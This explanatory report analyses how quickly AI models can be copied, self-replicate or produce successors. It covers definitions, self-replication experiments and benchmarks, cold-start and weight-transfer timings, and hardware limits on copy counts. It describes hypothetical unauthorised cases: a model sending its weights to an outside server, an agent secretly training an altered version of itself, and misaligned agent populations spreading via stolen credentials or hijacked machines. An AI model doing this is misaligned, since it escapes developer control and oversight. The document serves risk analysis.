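# How Fast AI Models Can Copy Themselves or Produce Successors, and the Role of Developer Permission

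## What counts as a copy, a self-replication and a successor

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the list can copy it like any other file and soon have the copy running on another machine. Training a better model occupies a data centre for weeks or months. Public discussion of AI risk often groups the two together. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. *Recital 110* of the European Union's AI Act lists the risks of models "making copies of themselves"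 and "training other models" separately. Separating them is more useful for questions about pace, because copying and training need different resources and run at very different speeds.

### Weights, harnesses and instances

The numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, describes a model as passing text through layers of simple connected units, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. Developers produce the weights through a training run, a computation in which the model makes predictions about its training data and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. In the main stage, pre-training, they do this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad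 knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, using less computation and much more human labour. Developers train the model on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), and they alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. They contain everything the model learned in training, so an exact copy of the file is a copy of the model. Given the same input, the copy computes the same probabilities for the next word as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently, as can a single copy asked twice.

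A model's practical abilities depend on more than its weights. On its own, a model takes in text and puts out text. To work as an agent, which means pursuing a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing the web, it needs a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model: the loop that repeatedly calls the model, the tools, the selection of text the model sees, and the safety controls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example of a harness, with Claude as the model inside it.

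The choice of harness can considerably affect how well a model performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 programming tasks in one harness (OpenCode) and 12% in another (Cursor). Those scores represent one success and six, which are too few to make the sixfold ratio reliable. Still, a thief who took only the weights could have the model but lack the harness it needs to work as an agent.

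An instance is one running deployment of a model's weights on hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model, from a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The two do not correspond one to one, because one chip can serve many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can move between servers in different states from one message to the next. The physical sense is the natural default for questions of speed, since deployments take up chips and somebody or something has to start them.

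A conversation also has its own state, which is not stored in the weights. As the model reads, it saves intermediate results for each word and uses them to process every later word. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that someone copying an agent could therefore copy the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions (the system prompt), or both of these and the entire conversation so far. A copy of the weights alone has all of the model's abilities but no record of what the original was doing.

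### Three events, with and without permission

Starting another instance means loading existing weights onto hardware and running them, regardless of who or what does it. This involves no learning.

A model self-replicates when its own actions produce a separate, working copy of it that can do the same again. This always starts a new instance, but ordinary software or a human operator can also start one without any self-replication.

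A successor is a new model with different weights, meant to replace or outperform an earlier one. Making one takes at least some training, whether people, AI agents or both do the work. If AI systems design and build their successors, which then build their own, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

Whether the developer allowed the event is a separate question. Each of the three can happen either way.

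| Event | The developer allowed it | The developer did not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance | Demand for a chatbot rises in the morning, and the company's software starts fifty more instances. | An employee takes the weights of an unreleased model home on a drive and runs them. |
| Self-replication | A laboratory instructs a model to copy itself onto an isolated test machine, and it does. | A model at work on some other task sends its weights and harness to a server outside the company and starts them there. |
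| Successor | A company gives its AI agents a computing budget and the job of training the next version. | An agent with access to a training cluster uses idle chips to train an altered version of itself that nobody asked for. |

The employee's case involves no misbehaviour by any AI, and the laboratory's case is self-replication in the full sense even though everyone involved agreed to it. Some definitions exclude the laboratory's case. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by Palisade Research, usefully separates propensity (whether an AI system seeks to replicate) from capability (whether it would succeed if it tried). But it includes hacking in the capability, so the agent must break into a target, copy its weights and harness there, and get the model running. That suits a study of escape, but as a general definition it mixes up what happened with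 whether anyone had agreed to it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a milder condition, under which an agent self-replicates when it deploys a complete replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines "without human supervision". Supervision is also different from permission, because a developer can authorise an agent to copy itself and then leave it unsupervised.

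### Definitions of self-replication

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described an abstract machine that would build a working copy of itself. The machine existed in a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell is in one of 29 states and changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. It had a tape holding a description of itself, a constructor that could read any such description and build what it specified, and a copier that duplicated the tape without interpreting it. The copier was necessary because a description cannot contain a full-length copy of itself. The constructor built a new machine from the tape, the copier made a second tape, and the new machine received that tape and could repeat the process.

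A model's weights, like von Neumann's tape, are used in two ways. During copying they are passive data, which the copying program doesn't need to interpret. Once a machine loads them, they govern what the model does. The parallel with von Neumann's constructor is looser. His machine built its offspring's body cell by cell, whereas a language model that copies itself relies on chips, an operating system and often much of the other software already being in place on the destination machine. How much a replicator can rely on its surroundings and still count as self-replicating is an open question, and current definitions for AI assume that the computer already exists. Von Neumann also wanted to know how machines could produce more complex machines, which in his scheme happens through changes to the tape. An exact copy of a model's weights contains no such change, so in AI this part of his question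 is about successors.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit modern definition of self-replication. An AI system self-replicates when it autonomously creates "a running, separated copy of itself", with the same functionality, on a device it has access to.

"Running" rules out copy-and-paste, since the replica must be a live service that accepts instructions. "Separated" means that the replica survives if the original goes down. Because of this condition, the researchers, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, favoured open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An agent that relies on a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 can copy its harness to a second machine, but both harnesses would still send their requests to OpenAI's servers, and both agents would stop if OpenAI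 switched those servers off. The replica must have the same functionality because it should then be able to replicate too. "Autonomously" means that the system works out and carries out the steps without help, even if a person tells it to replicate. In the main experiment, people gave that order and then did not intervene.

In the experiment, the whole agent was stored in a project folder containing the weights, the source code of the harness, scripts to start the model, a program to start the agent, and a list of required software packages from which the researchers had deliberately left some out. The agent had to pass an authentication step to obtain a fresh container (a lightweight virtual machine), move the folder there, install what was missing, start the model and then start the agent program. The researchers recorded a success when the model and the agent program were both running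 in the new container and answered queries, including a greeting from a human tester.

That check is weaker than the definition. A reply to a greeting shows that the replica is running, but it is weak evidence that the replica has the same functionality and no direct evidence that it could replicate again. If the files are identical, it is reasonable to infer both, though a copy with one wrong setting might return the greeting and then fail at anything harder.

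*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, starts from this definition and adds persistence, meaning that the copy must also last and work across different computing environments. It grades agents on two scales from 0 to 5. The replication scale begins with copying a file inside the agent's own working folder, then moves up through starting a new process, reaching a neighbouring container, reaching a remote machine and, at the top, spreading across networks. The persistence scale begins with a copy that ends when the process that made it ends. Higher levels include hidden background processes, scheduled restarts and, at the top, a foothold in the hardware itself.

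Grading replication makes sense because a copy that survives a reboot poses a different problem from one that doesn't, but the bottom of the scale is harder to defend. The benchmark's definition requires a functioning, running copy, yet level 0 is plain file copying, and Raizada and colleagues explicitly count copying a local file as self-replication. It is also somewhat unclear what their agents copied. The test containers had about one gigabyte of disk space by default, and the models tested included closed ones such as GPT-5. An agent running on a closed model can copy its own program, but the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Pan and colleagues would not call the result a replica, however long it persisted, because it lacks the separation they require.

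*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a population of misaligned agents (agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend) dies out and when it grows. Each "unit" in the population is an active AI system together with its tools, memory and resource budget. A system joins the population when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add units. Copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to the count only if it produces another such active system.

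Crawley and Tanaka do not require the new unit to be a copy. A population could grow by using stolen credentials for a commercial model, installing an open-weight model on a hijacked computer, smuggling out its own weights, or recruiting an AI system already running elsewhere. Their definition thus drops the resemblance between parent and offspring that is central for Pan and colleagues, but still requires the new unit to be able to continue. It is better for estimating how fast AI systems could multiply, but too permissive for judging whether a particular model can copy itself, because it would count offspring that share none of the model's weights.

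### Hard cases

Cloud companies run schedulers, ordinary programs that start and stop instances to match demand. When a scheduler starts another instance of a chatbot, the model does nothing to cause it, so this is not self-replication under any of the definitions.

It is harder to judge whether a model has replicated itself when an AI agent does the scheduler's job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario in which agents must balance the load on a model service, and a harsher one in which an automated process keeps scaling the services down. Suppose the service runs the agent's own weights and harness. If the agent transfers the files to a new machine and starts everything there, it meets the definition of Pan and colleagues, even though it was told only to manage capacity. If it only changes the number of servers from four to five in a control panel, the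 cloud company's software does all of the copying. The threshold lies somewhere between these cases, but none of the definitions specifies how much of the work the model must do itself. *SOCK* has the same gap, since an agent can reach persistence level 2 by adding one line to the operating system's task scheduler, which then relaunches the agent.

An agent with a large task often launches subagents, which are further runs of the same model that each do part of the work. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They also cite the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 subagents. Subagents typically depend on the agent that launched them, the controller, and use weights that were already loaded. In that case, launching them is not self-replication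 as Pan and colleagues define it. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one unit as long as they act as one system.

The number of instances depends on what is being counted. Each subagent is a new virtual instance in Beckmann and Butlin's sense, but seventeen of them may fit on hardware that was already running, which adds no physical instances. Counting conversations gives a measure of how much work is going on. Arbel and colleagues, who are concerned with legal liability, count agents by their goals. They treat copies that pursue one coherent set of goals as one agent, and copies with their own goals as separate agents.

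If somebody copies a model's weights but never runs them, the model exists twice but there is no new instance. Pan and colleagues do not count this as self-replication, and Crawley and Tanaka do not count it as an additional unit. *SOCK* is the exception. Its level 0 task requires only a duplicate file in the working folder, and its level 2 task requires only a copy in a neighbouring container. Neither copy has to run, which conflicts with the benchmark's own requirement of a running copy. A dormant copy can still be serious, because anyone with suitable hardware can load the file to create an instance, and the developer cannot recall it.

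The sharpest disagreement is over how to classify a model that installs a different model. Several early evaluations tested this. According to Pan and colleagues, the agents in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests installed Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and those in a test by the evaluation group METR installed an older one, GPT-J. Pan and colleagues consider this a lesser task because the installed model could not go on to replicate, whereas a true replica could. That is true of a small model without a harness, but not of installed models in general. In their own experiment, every system tested was an open-weight model in a harness, and some copied themselves.

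An agent that installs a capable open-weight model along with a harness may therefore leave behind a system that replicates better than the agent does. The agent has started another instance of someone else's model. It has not self-replicated by Pan and colleagues' definition, but it has added a unit by Crawley and Tanaka's, provided the new system joins in. It has not made a successor either, since the installed weights already existed.

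Compressed copies fall between exact copies and successors. Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This changes the weights but does not require training, and with moderate rounding the model behaves much as before. Pan and colleagues' definition requires "the same functionality" but states no tolerance, so it is unclear whether a rounded copy qualifies, although it would easily pass their greeting test. It seems most sensible to call it a copy with some loss, and to accept that heavy enough compression produces a different and worse model, with no exact point at which it stops being a copy.

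In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Like compression, this often yields a smaller model, but the student has its own weights from training, so it is a new model and not a copy. It can be a successor if its developers intend it to replace the teacher, for instance because it is cheaper to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distillation cannot directly advance the best capabilities, because it needs an existing teacher.

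Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy and trains it a little further. The amount of training does not reliably predict how different the result will be. Beckmann and Butlin describe research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code gave models a malicious persona that also appeared in unrelated contexts. Such a model keeps most of the original's abilities, but few people would call it the same system. Other fine-tuning changes only the tone of the answers. Arbel and colleagues consider an agent that receives updated weights, then a modified system prompt, then fresh context. They compare it to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and find no principle that determines when the original agent ends.

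Whether a fine-tuned copy counts as a successor depends on its purpose. It is a successor if its developers intend it to replace or outperform the original, and a variant if they keep it alongside the original for a specialized task. This definition covers both minor updates and models trained from scratch. Developers often fine-tune a deployed model repeatedly to keep it up to date without repeating pre-training, so minor successors can follow one another much faster than models that need a full training run, which takes weeks or months. Any estimate of how quickly successors appear therefore depends on how large a change must be to count.

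## How long it takes to start another copy

To start another instance, an operator needs free hardware with enough memory, a copy of the weights, and the software to run them. The cold start is everything that must happen before the new instance can answer its first request. In measurements published in 2026, cold starts took from about ten seconds to about ten minutes, depending on the model's size, where its weights were, and how much preparation someone had done. If the weights first have to be transferred over an ordinary internet connection, starting the instance can take most of a day.

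### What happens before the first answer

*PhOSv1* (2026) describes how an operator starts another copy of a model when demand rises. The operator's scheduler picks idle GPUs (the specialised chips that run models), starts an inference engine on their servers, and loads the weights. An inference engine is the program that receives requests, runs the model on the GPUs and returns the output. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines.

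On a shared cluster, the engine first needs a container to run in. *Firepool* (Goyal, Jha and colleagues, 2026) timed this step on LinkedIn's production servers. If the server already had the container's software on disk, the median wait was 22 seconds, most of it spent running set-up programs that every production container at LinkedIn runs. If the server had to download the software, the average wait ranged from 1.3 to 7.5 minutes and was longest for containers using eight GPUs. Starting eight containers at once on one server more than doubled the time each took. LinkedIn therefore keeps a supply of prepared containers, which met 94.7% of requests in a busy 14-hour period.

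Starting the engine adds to that time. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) times each stage in vLLM. The times below are for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters (weights), on a server that had the software installed but had never run the model.

| Stage | What the engine does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | Starts the program that receives requests and loads its software libraries | 7.5 s |
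| Engine initialisation | Starts a second program to control the GPU, loads the same libraries again and looks up the model's architecture | 17.2 s |
| Weight loading | Builds the model's layers in GPU memory and copies the weights into them from disk | 6.9 s |
| Compilation | Translates the model's code into fast instructions for this type of GPU | 24.4 s |
| Memory sizing | Runs the model on dummy input to see how much memory it needs, then reserves most of the rest for conversations | 12.6 s |
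| Recording and first answer | Records the GPU operations for one step of text generation, so that it can replay them quickly, then serves the first request | 5.7 s |

One complete start took 74.3 seconds. Kim and colleagues measured cold starts of 57 to 85 seconds across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Loading the weights took only 5 to 11% of that time.

Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, found that weight loading took a similar share of startup time, 7 to 10%, even though their engine could reuse compiled code from earlier runs. A better GPU barely helped, because most stages run on the server's CPU and took about as long on an H100 as on the much less powerful L40S. Extra CPU cores also help little, because the stages mostly run one after another.

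### Sharing the start-up work

Much of this work gives the same result on every server. Kim and colleagues had two servers prepare the same models independently, and the results were identical except for a few bytes of timing data in the compiled code. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the compiled code takes up 34 megabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for the weights, and reusing that code saves 27 seconds. Reusing a 748-byte description of the model's architecture saves another 10 seconds.

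In their system, CAIRN, the first server to start a model writes the weights and these results to a pool of memory that every server in the cluster can read. Each server also keeps a process ready with the libraries loaded and the GPU initialised, since those steps are the same for every model. Together these changes cut cold starts to 11 to 21 seconds on servers that had never run the model. The engine still has to record its GPU operations each time, because only the process that made a recording can replay it.

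Each cold start uses up one waiting process, so rapid starts on the same server depend on how fast the system can replace it. Building a replacement from scratch took 13.9 seconds, and copying part of it from a template took 7.6 seconds. In a one-hour test with 403 requests, no process was waiting for 28% of cold starts when the system built replacements from scratch, while one was waiting for every cold start when it used the template.

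This small experiment ran both servers as virtual machines on one physical computer and used part of that computer's memory to simulate the shared pool. The measurements leave out container preparation, and the first server to start a model still needs roughly the full time. Even so, the measurements show that much of the usual minute is repeated work that an operator can avoid.

### Larger models

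Cold starts take longer for larger models. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion.

Weight loading can also take up far more of the startup time. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), a technical post about SGLang, reports that Ling-2.6-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, took 527 seconds to start. Reading the weights from disk took 495 of those seconds, or 94%.

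The time needed to load a model's weights grows in proportion to their size, while compilation time depends on the number and complexity of its layers. Kabakibo and colleagues compared two models with 4 and 14 billion parameters but the same number of layers. Loading the saved compiled code took 4.55 seconds for the smaller model and 4.69 seconds for the larger.

Software settings also explain some of the difference. SGLang skips the compilation stage by default, and the LMSYS test recorded GPU operations for only three batch sizes (a batch size is the number of requests the engine processes together). More recordings can take much longer. In *Foundry*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, with recordings for 512 batch sizes. This took 650 seconds, excluding process start and weight loading. Their system saves the recordings for reuse, which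 cut the time to 3.9 seconds. Starting without recordings took 62 seconds, but the instance then generated text more slowly.

LMSYS avoids reloading the weights from disk on restarts by having a separate program keep them in GPU memory. A new engine process connects to them in 0.63 seconds, and total startup time falls to about 32 seconds. This helps after a crash, but not on GPUs that have never held the weights.

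### Copying weights from a running instance

New hardware can also load the weights from an instance that is already running. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) introduced R-Fork, which copies weights directly from one instance's GPU memory to another's. This bypasses the disks and the relatively slow connection between a server's main memory and its GPUs. For DeepSeek-R1, it cut loading time from several minutes to a few seconds.

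In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a rack of 72 GPUs connected by a very fast internal network. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and each copy occupied four GPUs with 217 gigabytes of weights on each. Starting from one loaded copy, they loaded the weights onto eight more machines at the same time in about 0.32 seconds. They put the time for R-Fork at 87 seconds.

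R-Fork was slow here because it made the eight copies one after another, at about 10.9 seconds each, most of it spent on preparation. In the mode that Zhu and colleagues tested, the software first sets up a communication group, with connections, memory buffers and routes between the GPUs. They measured 10 to 110 seconds for this set-up, while the weights could be transferred in about 0.3 seconds. FlashBoot doesn't need this group because the source machine shares a 64-byte reference to its GPU memory, which a new machine can use to read that memory directly after about 10 milliseconds of set-up.

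FlashBoot also stores the weights on each GPU as one continuous block. Weights are normally split into tens of thousands of separate pieces, and small transfers waste most of the network's capacity. The test network reached 47 gigabytes per second for a one-megabyte transfer and about 826 for transfers above two gigabytes.

When all eight machines copy in parallel from the same source, they have to share its outgoing bandwidth. Sending N copies of size S over an outgoing bandwidth of B takes N × S / B, so doubling the number of copies doubles the time. For eight copies of 217 gigabytes at 838 gigabytes per second, that is about 2.1 seconds, which matches the measurement.

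FlashBoot avoids this bottleneck by copying along a chain. The first new machine reads from the source, the second reads from the first, and so on, so no machine supplies more than one other. The weights move in small chunks, and each machine can pass on one chunk while receiving the next. With K chunks and a link speed of b, the ideal time is (S / b) × (K + N − 1) / K. FlashBoot used 809 chunks, so going from one new copy to eight adds less than 1% to the ideal time. In practice, the speed per copy fell from 806 to 715 gigabytes per second, and the transfer took 0.30 seconds, plus a little set-up time.

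The comparison with 87 seconds probably overstates the improvement for some set-ups. LMSYS reports that setting up R-Fork's communication groups takes hundreds of milliseconds, far less than Zhu and colleagues measured. Zhu and colleagues also left out R-Fork's second mode, which reads the source's memory directly. Neither point casts doubt on the 0.32-second figure.

More importantly, the 0.32 seconds covers only loading the weights from a copy already in GPU memory. The existing loaders that Zhu and colleagues tested took 73 to 117 seconds to read the model from disk. The new instances must also go through the other stages of a cold start. If these took about 32 seconds, as in the LMSYS test of a trillion-parameter model, all eight instances would be ready after about 32 seconds instead of 119. The whole startup would be less than four times faster, although loading alone is more than 270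 times faster.

Some systems start using new machines before the model has finished loading. In *λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), machines that have each received part of the model can answer requests together while the rest arrives. The system spread a 13-billion-parameter model across eight machines in under a second.

### Moving the weights to another site

Connection speed matters much more when the model is copied outside the rack. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro checkpoint, the set of files that contains its weights, is 805 gigabytes, or 6,440 gigabits at eight bits per byte. Dividing that by the connection speed in gigabits per second gives the shortest possible transfer time in seconds.

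| Connection | Time to move the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | about 18 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 minutes |
| 400 gigabits per second, the top speed that Yu and colleagues give for links between GPU servers | 16 seconds |
| FlashBoot's network inside one rack | under a second |

The rack is so fast partly because four GPUs on each machine receive their share of the weights in parallel. Servers in different racks can also use several links at once. In LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), engineers sent new weights for a trillion-parameter model to inference engines already running on other servers. Their method cut the time from 53 seconds to 7.2.

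Downloads are often slower than the connection's nominal speed. At 1 gigabit per second, 140 gigabytes of weights should take a little under 19 minutes. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured 40.7 minutes for a download of that size from cloud storage, averaging less than half a gigabit per second. At that rate, the 805-gigabyte checkpoint would take almost four hours. When the server already had the files on disk, making them available to a new instance took 11.7 seconds, regardless of their size.

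Further compression would help only a limited amount in this example because the checkpoint already uses about half a byte per parameter. At the common two bytes per parameter, every time in the table would be four times as long.

At 1 gigabit per second or less, the time needed to start another copy of a model this size depends mostly on the connection, since even a slow start of nine minutes adds little to the transfer time. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about as long as a slow cold start, so speeding up only one of them still leaves a wait of many minutes. The same calculation applies whether a thief copies the weights or the model sends them to a machine it was not given.

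If the weights are already on a local disk, start-up time usually depends on disk speed for a very large model and on CPU work for a small one. If a copy is already running in the same rack, transferring the weights takes negligible time, and start-up time depends on how much of the remaining work the operator has done in advance. These times assume that suitable GPUs are free, and the number of such GPUs limits how many copies can run in total.

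### New conversations and subagents

A new conversation usually needs no cold start. If a running instance has room, it can handle the conversation with the weights already in its memory. When the models were ready, Yuan and colleagues measured 0.08 to 0.81 seconds between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. When the same models needed a cold start, it made up at least 99.6% of the wait.

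*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a production service that works this way, distributing requests across up to eight instances that each process several requests together. The scheduler is set to keep four requests in progress per instance and adds instances when demand rises above that. It waits ten minutes between additions, which is longer than most of the cold starts above. In a service like this, the operator's settings can limit growth in instances more than start-up time does.

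A subagent normally starts just as quickly because it is one more conversation on a running instance and needs no new copy of the weights. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, when many requests arrived together at a newly started instance, each extra request added about 0.27 seconds to the wait for a first answer.

Several engine processes can also share one set of weights. The method in *Fast Engine Recovery* lets two services on the same GPU run separate engines from a single copy of the weights in memory. The second engine needs some start-up work but no additional hardware.

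An agent can start a hundred subagents within seconds if the running instances have room for them. The subagents share those instances' computing capacity, so each may work more slowly than a single agent would. Once the memory for conversations is full, further requests have to wait until others finish or the operator starts another instance.

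## How many copies can run at once, and how fast that number can grow

Hardly anyone has enough GPUs to run a million copies of a large model, because each copy needs several. Startup time limits growth less. Some cold starts already take a minute or less, and if every running copy started another one each minute, a single copy would become 1,048,576 after twenty minutes.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model in the FlashBoot test, occupied four GPUs per copy, so a million copies would need four million GPUs. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the research organisation Epoch AI counted 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs worldwide at the end of 2025. These were among the most powerful chips available and made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. A million copies of this model would have needed all of them, plus some older chips.

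The maximum number of instances that can run at once is the number of available GPUs divided by the number each instance needs. A rack of 72 GPUs holds 18 instances of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a population that started at one instance and doubled every minute would fill it in a little over four minutes. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs holds 25,000 instances and would fill in under fifteen minutes, so nearly 1,400 times as much hardware takes only about ten minutes longer to fill. Once the hardware is full, faster start-up makes no difference, and the population can grow only if somebody adds GPUs, takes them from other work or fits the model onto fewer of them.

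### How fast the ceiling rises

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's data centres have about 20 million AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects that number to double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027.

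An individual developer's computing power can grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives each developer's computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would provide the same amount. OpenAI's rose from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

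| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity for running agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4× | about 6 months |
| World computing power (8-bit operations), mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Number of AI chips, forecast to the end of 2028 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World computing power, Dean's forecast to the end of 2027 | 2.25× | 10 months |

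Even the shortest of these doubling times is about 240,000 times as long as the one minute in the opening example.

Agent capacity grew faster because running agents depends heavily on memory. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload behind Epoch AI's index. Each agent keeps 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier context in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. On this workload, one GB300 matches eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, though its advantage in raw speed is much smaller. The index is an estimate of what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with a real AI model, Kimi K3, the chip reached about half of the estimated throughput. If older chips come closer to their estimates, capacity actually grew less than 4.6-fold.

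Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI expects the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, to multiply capacity per GPU by about 2.2.

Manufacturing limits growth over the longer run. Dean splits the 2.25-fold annual growth into a 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold increase in production. He expected production to be held back by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. He expected silicon wafers to be in ample supply through 2027, but then to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the computing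 power of each year's new chips would then double only every 16 months.

Part of OpenAI's growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue forever. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then follow total chip production more closely. Construction time could also slow their growth. In one projection, Epoch AI assumes that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing stock adds a year to the time between deciding to build and having the chips in use.

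A thief, or a model spreading without permission, might get around the limit set by the original owner's chips by taking over other people's. The number of chips in the world, and the other work running on the ones taken over, would still limit how many copies could run.

### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

The number of instances is a poor measure of how much work they can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks GPT-5 could already perform. Epoch divided the number of tokens GPT-5 generates in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day.

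Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate per day in two ways, the first of which starts from its hardware. Press reports implied that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. Epoch AI estimated that chips running models reach 5 to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) per day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so one token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10^25 by those figures gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

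The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI added 25% for software that calls the model directly, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Human output is harder to estimate. People think at perhaps 380 words a minute, or about 182,000 words (240,000 tokens) in eight hours. Dividing OpenAI's daily output of 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, in which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would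 equal that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined these approaches and estimated a median of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is useful mainly as an order of magnitude. Most of the relevant uncertainty comes from the conversion rate between human and machine tokens, since the median is less than a tenth of the estimate based on thinking speed.

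An older method divides the available computing power by a guess at the human brain's, often 10^15 FLOP per second, instead of counting tokens. A brain running all day would use 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would run about 116,000 brains for a day. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That ratio appears to be a mistake, because Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million is about 60 times 116,000.

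Even a sixtyfold gap is an overstatement, because Epoch AI counts workers who work eight hours a day, while the brains in this calculation run all day and night. In eight-hour days, 116,000 brains equal about 347,000 workers. That reduces the gap to about twentyfold and puts the brain-based figure just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Neither method is well grounded, since nobody knows how much computation a brain performs or whether a model needs the same amount.

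"Human-equivalent" also covers only the tasks that the model can do, which is still a restriction with newer models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, staff tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### The 2026 update

A year after the first estimate, Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many agents the world's new hardware could run. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted the shipments into GB300-equivalent GPUs, then multiplied by the number of agents each GPU can run at once. They count each uninterrupted session of a model as one agent.

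With the most capable models, the hardware could support enough agents, running day and night, to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 to 167 million agents, since each would run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents. The choice of model therefore changes the total by a factor of 11 to 57, more than several years of growth in chip production would.

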